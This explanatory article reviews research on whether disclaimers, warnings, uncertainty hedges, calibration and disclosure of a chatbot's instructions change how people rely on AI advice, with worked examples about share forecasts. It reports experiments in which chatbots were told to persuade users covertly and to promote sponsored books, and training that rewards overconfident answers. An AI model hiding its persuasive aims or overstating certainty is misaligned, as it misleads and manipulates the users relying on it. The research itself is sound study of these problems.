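In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review 18 studies of people using AI for a practical purpose, such as choosing a car, answering a quiz or looking up a symptom. They focus mainly on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by an AI system. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for a company to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied.

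According to the reviewers' summaries, only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning or disclaimer, and none had people invest money. The reviewers' conclusion may well be right, but it is based on much less evidence than the number of studies suggests.

Blanchard and colleagues also point out that nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the AI, but few measured whether people doubted an answer or tried to check it. So when a warning makes no difference, researchers usually can't tell why. People may have ignored the warning, or they may have taken it seriously and checked the answer without finding the error.

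None of the studies compared riskier subjects with safer ones, so it remains unknown whether people who see the same warning check a share tip more carefully than a recipe.

### A warning beside a second opinion

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning almost identical to the one under the battery forecast in the earlier example. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each written to fit two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could switch. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

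Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The title's word "fail" is stronger than these figures justify, because the estimate is imprecise. The odds of switching were 1.09 times as high with the warning, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. A switching rate of 15.3% corresponds to odds of about 0.18, so the ends of the interval correspond roughly to these odds with the warning:

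0.18 × 0.46 ≈ 0.083, or a switching rate of about 8%

0.18 × 2.59 ≈ 0.47, or a switching rate of about 32%

The trial might have been too small to detect an effect even if the warning had halved or doubled the students' reliance on ChatGPT.

There was also little reliance to reduce. The average weight of advice was 0.15, which in a choice between two diagnoses is the share of cases in which students switched. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. The Korean pension savers had a higher average weight of advice, 0.41. A warning could reduce reliance more among people like them, so a null result among wary medical students doesn't show that it would fail there.

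Among the students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who had not. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If it is real, the warning made some students think harder about advice they were going to reject anyway.

Spearing and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger warning than a one-line notice by giving people a message meant to discredit AI as a source before they saw misinformation written by AI. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the message lowered people's trust in AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims on their reasoning. This is consistent with the young British investors who knew that AI can be inaccurate but still thought its output was enough to invest on.

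### One disclaimer on two tasks

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that a disclaimer helped people judge advice on logic questions but not advice on numerical estimates. They recruited 400 Americans online and analysed the answers of 397. Each person answered two hard, five-option logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in each of two photographed jars.

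Participants first answered every question alone, then read advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. A correct option or an estimate within 10% of the true count earned a small bonus. Bo and colleagues controlled the quality of the advice, and about half of it was bad. This was far worse than a good chatbot's usual record, but it let them see how people treated good and bad advice.

One group saw plain advice, with an answer and an explanation. A second saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer to "verify this information" and adapt it to their problem, because the model might not have their full context. For a third group, red or pink highlighting marked words that the model had been less certain of when it wrote them. The last group saw only the reasoning and had to work out the answer themselves.

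The table covers the cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer. For the jars, a person counts as following the advice if their answer moved more than halfway to the advised number.

| | Plain advice | With disclaimer | With highlighting | Without the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Logic: followed bad advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
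| Jars: followed good advice | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Jars: followed bad advice | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45% |

Whether a number was good advice depended on the person's first guess. One jar held 403 chickpeas, so someone who had guessed 150 would improve their estimate by moving towards advice of 300, even though 300 was wrong.

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed bad advice less often and good advice no less often. Highlighting and removing the answer reduced how often people followed bad advice even further. People also followed good advice less often with these interventions, although that difference could be due to chance. To judge appropriate reliance, Bo and colleagues divided the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. The disclaimer raised the ratio from 1.17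 to 1.62 on the logic questions and was the only intervention that improved it by a statistically significant amount.

On the jars, the ratio rose only from 1.32 to 1.38. People who saw the disclaimer gave the advice less weight overall. The share who adopted advice almost exactly fell from 32% to 21% when the advice was bad, and seems to have fallen from 47% to 39% when it was good. The disclaimer therefore mostly made people less willing to follow advice, whether good or bad.

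Under the formula for good decisions introduced earlier, the disclaimer's effect depends on how often the chatbot's advice is good. If half the advice is good, the disclaimer raises the number of good decisions about contradictory advice from 55 to about 64 in every 100 on the logic questions, but makes almost no difference on the jars (59.5 and 60.5). If 80% of the advice is good, the disclaimer still helps on the logic questions, but on the jars it lowers the number of good decisions from about 72 to about 69.

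The improvement on the logic questions may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons between plain advice and the other versions across the two tasks, and about two would be expected to look significant even if none of the versions had any effect. The improvement had a p-value of 0.04, only just below the usual limit of 0.05, and the groups' final scores on the logic questions did not differ detectably. However, Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer also reduced students' reliance on wrong answers from an AI model.

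People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, with all groups combined, confidence rose more after people misjudged the advice than after they judged it correctly. But with the disclaimer, people who followed bad advice gained less confidence than people who followed good advice. An investor who sees a disclaimer might therefore put less money into a bad tip, even if they still follow it.

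In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the disclaimer reduced how far people moved towards the advised numbers but made no detectable difference to how accurate they thought the advice was. Blanchard and colleagues read this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but that description fits the study by Spearing and colleagues better.

### Whether a price forecast is more like a logic question or a jar

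Bo and colleagues only tentatively explain the difference between the tasks. The disclaimer may have added just enough effort to interrupt people's habit of accepting the answer to a logic question. The advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, so some people may have taken it as a shortcut while others ignored it.

Another possible reason is that the disclaimer told people to verify the advice, and they could do this only on the logic questions. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a doubtful reader can recheck the argument. Most of the beans were hidden behind other beans, so nobody could count them. Bo and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, telling people to verify advice works only when they are able to do so.

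Judging a price forecast is more like guessing the number of beans in a jar. In both cases, a user can partly accept a suggested number, and nobody can confirm it when the decision has to be made. The forecast is harder to judge in one respect, because the future price isn't settled yet, while the number of beans is. A general disclaimer on the battery forecast might therefore lower the user's expected price from £9.50 to £9. Since the shares cost £8, the user would still expect a profit and might still buy them.

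Users can check some parts of a forecast, much as they can check the answer to a logic question. If the chatbot says the battery maker's profits doubled last year, the user can look up the accounts. The user can also see, without outside information, that putting all £5,000 into one company leaves them exposed if that company fails. A disclaimer that tells users to verify the forecast may have more effect on how they treat these parts than on how they treat the predicted price.

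The size of the effect in ordinary use is hard to predict because participants, like the Korean pension savers, had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. If ordinary users rely on the advice more heavily, there would be more reliance for a disclaimer to correct, but those users may also read the advice less critically.

### Warnings that identify the likely errors

A general warning leaves users to guess which answers to doubt. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) instead gave people descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that these descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three subject areas. They call this kind of warning promising but caution that the evidence is limited.

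Telling people how accurate an AI adviser is overall can also help. In the experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell truth from lies with an AI's help. People who relied on a poor adviser without knowing how poor it was did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered when the researchers revealed its accuracy. A good adviser improved people's judgements whether or not they knew its accuracy.

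This is a much better result than a uniform fall in reliance, because the disclosure protected people from the bad adviser and still let them benefit from the good one. An accuracy figure is boilerplate, since it stays the same from one answer to the next, but unlike an error notice it differs between good and bad systems. The participants had expected too much of the AI, and seeing the figure corrected their expectations.

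A chatbot's provider could add both a targeted warning and an accuracy disclosure to market forecasts. Given the errors in the Spanish regulator's test, the warning beside the battery forecast might read: "Chatbots sometimes use figures from the wrong company. Check that these results belong to the battery maker." The disclosure, based on the same test, might read: "Forecasts like this one were right 55 times in 100, little better than tossing a coin."

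The targeted warning gives users something to check, but it covers only the facts behind a forecast. A user who confirms that the accounts belong to the right company may then trust the price target more than it deserves. The accuracy disclosure covers the forecast itself, but it requires past results from the same model on the same kind of question. Providers release new models faster than anyone can collect those results for three-month share tips.

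Targeted warnings might also have a drawback similar to the implied truth effect. A list of known weaknesses could lead users to think the chatbot is reliable at everything else. The provider would also need to keep testing for new kinds of error to keep the list up to date, which a general warning doesn't require.

### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

A user may also need to know that someone has told the chatbot what to recommend. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment on this with 1,500 British adults and 60 political issues. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated their support again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

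One group received no disclosure. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it stating that the content was AI-generated. The last group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

| Disclosure | Average rise in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

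The estimate for the AI label is far more precise than that for the warning to medical students. After adjustment, the 90% confidence interval for the label's effect ran from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 2.1, so at best it removed only a small part of the chatbot's influence. People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. But at least 98% of people knew they had been talking to an AI even without a label, and the label gave them no information they could use.

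The instructions did tell people something new, and they halved the chatbot's influence. People who saw them mentally argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. On average, they also sent slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure. However, political opinions have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether people resisted weak arguments more than strong ones. A disclosure that made investors discount good and bad arguments equally would have the drawbacks of any uniform fall in reliance.

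Naming the promoted products was less effective in an online bookshop. In the experiments for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose one e-book to receive. The researchers marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and promoted those books in different ways. They also asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The last column shows the share of each person's named books that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

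| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

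The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on the standard errors, the true effect is probably between a fall of about 12 points and a rise of about 1. Persuasion had raised the share by 34 points compared with simply listing the books first, so even a 12-point fall would have reversed only about a third of that increase. The results were similar for all five AI models in the experiments.

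Many people don't seem to have connected the labels with the chatbot's behaviour. Although the shop had warned them and labelled the books, their average score for identifying sponsored ones was only 35%. After the experiment, Salvi and colleagues explained its purpose, told everyone which books had been sponsored, and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take $1 instead. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start.

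These results don't necessarily conflict with the political experiment. People who have an opinion about a policy can return to it when they learn that a chatbot is trying to change their mind, but someone looking for a new book has no earlier choice to return to and still needs a recommendation. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, so a sponsored book could be as good as any other, and buying one wasn't a mistake. Finally, the political disclosure showed people the actual instruction to persuade them and hide it, which is more alarming than a familiar "Sponsored" tag.

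An investor looking for a share tip is probably more like the book buyer than the voter. Greubel and colleagues gave fund investors a vague disclosure of a bank's interest, and it had no detectable effect either. A disclosure that read "The bank has told this chatbot to recommend Fund A" would be more like the one that worked in the political experiment, but nobody has tested it. It would also rely on the bank to describe the instructions truthfully.

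Many chatbots have no instructions to favour a particular share or fund, but their forecasts can still be wrong. Disclosing their instructions would not help a user spot these errors.

### Whether a disclaimer can increase trust

A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes might make it seem more honest, and so lead users to trust its forecasts more. The direct evidence for this is a few written comments in Todkar's pilot study, including one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. These comments show that some people can react this way, but not how many do or whether the disclaimer makes them more likely to act on the answer.

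Experiments that measured people's reactions have not found that disclaimers increase trust. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on scientific information written by AI. The type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived the text and only minor effects on how they perceived its authorship. In the experiment with logic questions and jars, people who saw the disclaimer rated the advice as less helpful than did people who saw advice without it. In the political experiment, any effect of the AI label on warmth towards the chatbot was small, although that label did not include a warning about errors.

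*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) tested labels meant to reassure investors. Participants decided how much money, up to €100,000, to entrust to a financial adviser. Some were told the adviser was an opaque AI, others that it was a certified AI, and others that it was formally proven, meaning that someone had proved mathematically that the software meets its specification. The amounts did not differ significantly between the three groups, though they tended to be larger with stronger assurances. If a claim of proven quality has so little effect on how much people invest, a warning about possible errors is unlikely to raise the amount by much.

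It is still plausible that disclaimers make some users more trusting. Blanchard and colleagues cite consumer research in which people who thought about a seller's tactics found the seller more credible when the tactics themselves seemed credible. They note that nobody has studied whether people see an AI adviser's disclaimers this way. An average effect near zero could also result from some users becoming warier after reading a disclaimer while others become more trusting.

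## Stating the uncertainty in the forecast itself

Unlike a boilerplate disclaimer, a hedge can express more doubt about some forecasts than others. It may be verbal, such as "I'm not sure", or numerical, such as the chance of a loss. Experiments on how readers respond to an AI's hedges have used medical questions, exam questions and trivia rather than market forecasts. However, some studies have checked whether the ranges AI models give for market returns are accurate.

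### One index forecast with and without a range

Suppose a user with £5,000 asks a chatbot what a share index will do over the next month. The chatbot answers that the index will rise 2%, with the usual disclaimer underneath that it can make mistakes. Another chatbot also forecasts a 2% rise, but adds that the change has an 80% chance of being between −3.9% and +7.9%, and that the index has about a one-in-three chance of falling. Only the second answer lets the user work out that £5,000 in an index fund will probably be worth between about £4,800 and £5,400 in a month.

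The range requires one more number, the index's volatility, which is the standard deviation of its returns. Suppose this is 16% a year. If each month's return is independent of the others, the monthly variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to the annual variance. The monthly standard deviation is therefore

16% / √12 ≈ 4.6%

In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the average. This gives a range of

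2% ± 1.28 × 4.6% ≈ −3.9% to +7.9%

If the forecast is a 2% rise over a month and the standard deviation is 4.6%, the user loses money when the return is more than 2/4.6 ≈ 0.43 standard deviations below the forecast, which happens about 33% of the time. A rise of 2% a month compounds to about 27% a year, so this is a very optimistic forecast, and it still leaves a substantial chance of a loss.

The normal distribution understates the risk of extreme months. According to this calculation, the index should fall by 15% or more in a month about once in 700 years, but the S&P 500 fell by more than that in both October 1987 and October 2008. Such extreme months make little difference to an 80% range, but they matter a great deal to someone who has borrowed to invest.

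The calculation also treats the 2% and the 16% as correct. The table shows what happens if they are not.

| Assumption | 80% range | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both figures are correct | −3.9% to +7.9% | 33% |
| The 2% is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3 points | −5.1% to +9.1% | 36% |
| The forecast should have been 1% | −4.9% to +6.9% | 41% |
| Volatility doubles to 32% | −9.8% to +13.8% | 41% |

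Chatbots may well forecast returns that are too high. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for individual shares, without naming the companies, and prompted it to forecast the next month's return. Its almost 10,000 forecasts averaged 2.2%, while the actual average return was about 1.15%. Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative.

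### How readers respond when an AI expresses doubt

People tend to treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answers. Participants chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time, whether the answer began with a confident phrase such as "I'm certain it's" or a plain "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A forecast that the index will rise 2%, with no stated uncertainty, may therefore seem certain to many users.

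Zhou and colleagues also tested nine models available in 2023, and only 5% of the answers to ordinary exam questions expressed any confidence or doubt. When the researchers asked the models to express it, 47% of the confidently worded answers were wrong. Newer models sometimes give a numerical range without prompting. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *QuantSightBench* that models such as GPT-5.1 do so when asked to forecast a quantity such as a city's population.

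*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), another early experiment, tested whether the wording of a hedge matters. The 404 American participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Some had no AI help, while the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

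| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person doubt reduced agreement and improved accuracy, while the smaller effects of impersonal doubt could be due to chance. Participants' comments suggest a possible reason. People who saw first-person doubt more often attributed it to the AI's own limitations, while those who saw impersonal doubt more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting sources. If this is the reason, "I'm not sure the index will rise" would make readers doubt the chatbot, but they may take "the market outlook is uncertain" as a fact about the market that the chatbot has already allowed for.

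Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong. When the AI was wrong, adding first-person doubt to an answer raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. When the AI was right, it lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If the AI is right in a share *s* of its answers, random hedges of this kind help as long as

8.4 × (1 − *s*) > 3.0 × *s*

which means as long as *s* is below about 74%. For impersonal doubt, the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough because the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. They do show why an experiment in which half the answers are wrong can make indiscriminate doubt look better than it would with a more accurate chatbot.

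Providers that hedge may also lose customers. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system averaged 2.91 among people who saw first-person hedges and 3.25 among those who saw none.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted this design for 192 people and had a model estimate its own uncertainty. Some participants saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, others a score for each step of the reasoning, and others uncertain words shaded red. None of these formats detectably improved accuracy. The single score had no clear effect on agreement with the AI, while the shading raised agreement from 67% to 73%. In the earlier test by Bo and colleagues, however, highlighting had reduced how often people followed bad advice on logic questions.

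Showing people a confidence score for each step made them check less. They clicked on a source for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and searched the internet less. They may have felt that the AI had already done the checking. An investor who sees separate confidence scores for a company's sales, profits and share price might likewise skip reading its accounts.

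Presentation may partly explain the difference from the earlier result, since "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer is hard to miss and needs no interpretation. The models' uncertainty scores may also have been too low on wrong answers. Explaining the uncertainty doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explaining its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

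### Doubting a forecast without having a better one

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's confidence its answers convey to readers. In their experiments, 301 Americans read AI answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities for those answers.

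When one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the model's internal confidence is higher for the right one about 75–78% of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that their explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers, so a full page of reasons for the 2% rise could make that forecast seem more reliable than it is.

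Steyvers and colleagues also collected ratings of answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions, participants also gave their own answers, but these were no more accurate. Most people didn't know the subjects well enough to improve on the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result, in which users struggled with the same cases that the AI had low confidence in.

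Investors can respond to an uncertain forecast by risking less money, but people answering a trivia question have no similar option. A user who learns that the index has a 33% chance of falling can't produce a better forecast, but can invest £2,000 instead of £5,000, or leave next month's rent in a savings account. Stating the probability might therefore help more with an investment than with a trivia question. Nobody has tested this with AI market forecasts.

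The range must cover the period for which the user plans to invest, or it could discourage sensible saving. If the index returns an average of 6% a year with the same 16% volatility, the normal approximation gives about a 46% chance of a loss over one month, 35% over one year and 5% over 20 years. This calculation ignores compounding and assumes the 6% average is right. Someone choosing a pension fund who sees only the monthly figure may decide that shares are little better than a coin toss.

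### How people judge human forecasters who hedge

Research on human advisers suggests that whether users dismiss a forecast with a wide range, as providers may fear, depends on the wording. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. The forecasts covered shares, sports and weather, according to LSJ's *Confident advisers valued over certain ones*. People rated advisers who were "not sure" lower than confident ones, but did not mark advisers down for giving a range or a probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. However, they disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

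A range can even make a forecast more persuasive. In all but one of a later set of studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people were more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser included a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Adding a range of −3.9% to +7.9% to the index forecast could therefore lead more people to rely on it. That would be good if the range were accurate and people used it to decide how much to invest. But a provider that adds a range to discourage people from investing may encourage them instead.

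Uncertainty also seems to reduce trust in a source less when it is stated in numbers than in words. National Affairs' *No clue* reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Stating uncertainty about facts only slightly reduced trust in the numbers and their source, and most of the reduction came from verbal statements.

Extra decimal places create the opposite problem, since they suggest knowledge that the forecaster doesn't have. With a monthly standard deviation of 4.6 points, distinguishing an average return of 2.13% from one of 2% would take about

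(2 × 4.6 / 0.13)² ≈ 5,000 months

of returns, or more than 400 years. The managers who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price were more likely to give decimals, but that doesn't show that readers find precise forecasts more credible. Still, a chatbot loses nothing by rounding to 2%.

Readers can misread ranges, too. They could take −3.9% as the worst that can happen, when about one month in ten should be worse. Writing "You have a one-in-ten chance of losing more than £196" prevents this mistake. Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misread numerical and visual displays of uncertainty. They also cite an experiment on house valuations by Prabhudesai and colleagues, where quantile dot plots, which show equally likely outcomes as dots, made people slow down and think more analytically. For the index, a plot with 20 dots would place seven below zero, and a reader could count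 those seven to see the chance of a loss.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often their forecasts come true. For example, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside their 80% ranges. Professional experience doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of US stock market returns from company executives. The actual return fell inside the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time.

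Under a normal distribution, ranges that perform this badly are about 2.7 times too narrow. The same error in the index example would shrink the 80% range to between −0.2% and +4.2%. A reader who trusted it would infer a 12% chance of a loss instead of 33%. An overconfident range can mislead users more than a forecast of 2% with no range, because it appears to account for the risk.

Forecasters learn too little from bad results. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) followed individual finance chiefs over 12 years and found that their forecasts were right on average but their ranges were far too narrow. When an outcome fell outside their range, they widened their next range by about 7.5 percentage points, but Benefits Canada reports that good calibration would have required another 23.1 points.

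GPT-4o did much better in the test by Chen and colleagues. Its 80% ranges contained the next month's return 76.9% of the time. This may be partly because its task was easier, since it was given each share's past returns, while the executives had to forecast the whole market without such help. The range containing the middle 80% of each share's past returns would have done slightly better than the model, capturing 79.0% of outcomes.

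Models do worse on other kinds of forecast. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as a silver shortage or a climate finance commitment, and let them search news articles. The best model's ranges, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained 79.1% of the answers, and the worst model's contained 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and all the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the truth. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) reports that a forecasting system's 90% ranges for the US dollar against the Canadian dollar contained only 54–63% of outcomes before correction.

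A forecaster can capture every outcome by giving very wide ranges, so tests of ranges need to penalise width as well as misses. The Winkler interval score, which Qin and Andriushchenko use in a modified form, adds the width of the range to a penalty for each miss. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. If the index follows the normal distribution in the example, three possible ranges would have these average scores (lower is better).

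| 80% range | Width in points | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2% to +4.2% | 4.3 | 23.5 |
| −3.9% to +7.9% | 11.8 | 16.2 |
| −48% to +52% | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The narrow range gets the smallest penalty in months when the return falls inside it, but its misses add more to its total penalty over time. The range that reflects the forecast's actual uncertainty has the lowest average penalty.

### The same "may" in every forecast

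A hedge is uninformative if it appears in every forecast. If a chatbot writes that the index, the battery shares and gold may each rise, a reader cannot tell which forecast is safest to rely on. Probabilities can have the same weakness. A chatbot that put the chance of a loss at 37% every month would be perfectly calibrated if the index fell in 37% of months, but its forecasts would not help a reader tell a good month from a bad one.

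*Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* (2026) describes a test of forecasting next-day market risk. A procedure for calibrating a language model's risk scores against past results gave the scores no weight, so the calibrated forecasts would have been the same without the model. A simple count of news headlines did improve the forecasts.

Stated confidence can also vary without carrying any information. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank ten shares by their expected return over the next week and state its confidence in the ranking. Its confidence averaged 0.73 and varied between rankings, but taking it into account didn't improve the forecasts.

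Providers might instead withhold the forecasts a model is least sure of, but this would remove many good ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%. That estimate is for factual questions. Share prices are harder to predict, so filtering forecasts this way would probably discard an even larger proportion of the correct ones.

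Training has rewarded models for leaving out doubt. Zhou and colleagues examined human-rated answers used to train models and found that raters chose hedged answers less often than plain ones. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, gave plain statements about capital cities an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Raters' preference for firm answers to trivia questions could therefore teach a chatbot to sound certain when it forecasts next month's stock index.

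Unreliable hedges also have lasting effects. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, groups of 25 people answered 50 questions with an AI's help and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. When the AI's wording always matched its accuracy, people made the right choice 97% of the time. For another group, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 questions, and its wording was accurate after that. On the questions where its wording matched its accuracy, this group made the right choice only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for people whose AI had started out too doubtful. The groups were small, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. If the pattern holds for investors, a few confident early mistakes would make a chatbot's later hedges less useful, even after the provider had made the hedges accurate.

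### When several models agree

Agreement between chatbots is good evidence for a forecast only if the models would make different mistakes. A user who doubts the 2% forecast might ask four other chatbots and feel reassured when they all forecast about 2%. Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude the same past returns for the S&P 500 and asked whether the market would rise or fall over the next six months. The correlation between their answers over time was 0.78, even though different companies had trained them.

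The value of asking more models falls quickly as their errors become more alike. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*, their average is as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasts. If the five chatbots' errors were as closely correlated as the market views of ChatGPT and Claude, they would be worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.78) ≈ 1.2 independent forecasts. Even 100 chatbots would be worth only about 1.3. The correlation between errors may be lower than the correlation between views, but nobody can assume that it is zero.

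Shared biases can lead the models to the same bad forecast. GPT-4o gave high rankings to shares that had just done well, but weekly returns tended to reverse, and its rankings were slightly misleading about later returns. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same bias in monthly forecasts, where each extra percentage point in a share's latest monthly return raised the model's forecast for the next month by about 0.39 points.

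People extrapolate from recent prices too. On a site where investors competed to rank shares, users' average rankings favoured recent winners and had a modest positive correlation with GPT-4o's. After a strong month for the index, a user and five chatbots could all predict a further rise, largely because they were all extrapolating from the same recent prices.

The spread of the chatbots' answers shows how closely they agree, so it shouldn't be used as the forecast's range. Even if five chatbots forecast rises between 1.8% and 2.3%, the index's monthly standard deviation is still 4.6 points.

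### Checking calibration on past forecasts

To check calibration, a provider or a patient user can group past forecasts by stated probability and count how often the event happened in each group. The table shows invented results for 200 forecasts of whether an index would fall.

| Stated chance of a fall | Forecasts | Falls expected | Falls that happened | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 14 | 28% |
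| 30% | 100 | 30 | 36 | 36% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 24 | 48% |

Falls were more common when the chatbot gave them a higher probability, but it badly underestimated the risk in the months it rated safest. If the forecasts were independent, 14 falls where 5 were expected would rarely happen by chance, while 36 where 30 were expected easily could. A user could reasonably treat a stated 10% as closer to 28%.

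The expected calibration error summarises such a table by averaging the gaps between stated and actual shares, weighted by the number of forecasts:

(50 × 18 + 100 × 6 + 50 × 2) / 200 = 8 percentage points

This average can hide the 18-point gap that matters most to a cautious investor, so it helps to look at the groups as well. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). It can be calculated for each forecast, and it is lower, which is better, when forecasts distinguish good months from bad ones. *FinBench* (2026) describes a small trial in which two models put the chance of a rise in Microsoft's shares at 55% and 56%, and the rise didn't happen. Their scores were 0.55² ≈ 0.30 and 0.56² ≈ 0.31, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have earned.

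Ranges are simpler to check because a reader can count how many outcomes fall inside them. Out of 40 independent 80% ranges, about 32 should contain the outcome, and anything from 27 to 37 is compatible with good calibration. The executives' ranges would have contained about 14, so 40 forecasts would easily have been enough to show their poor calibration. GPT-4o's shortfall is smaller and would take roughly 700 forecasts to detect.

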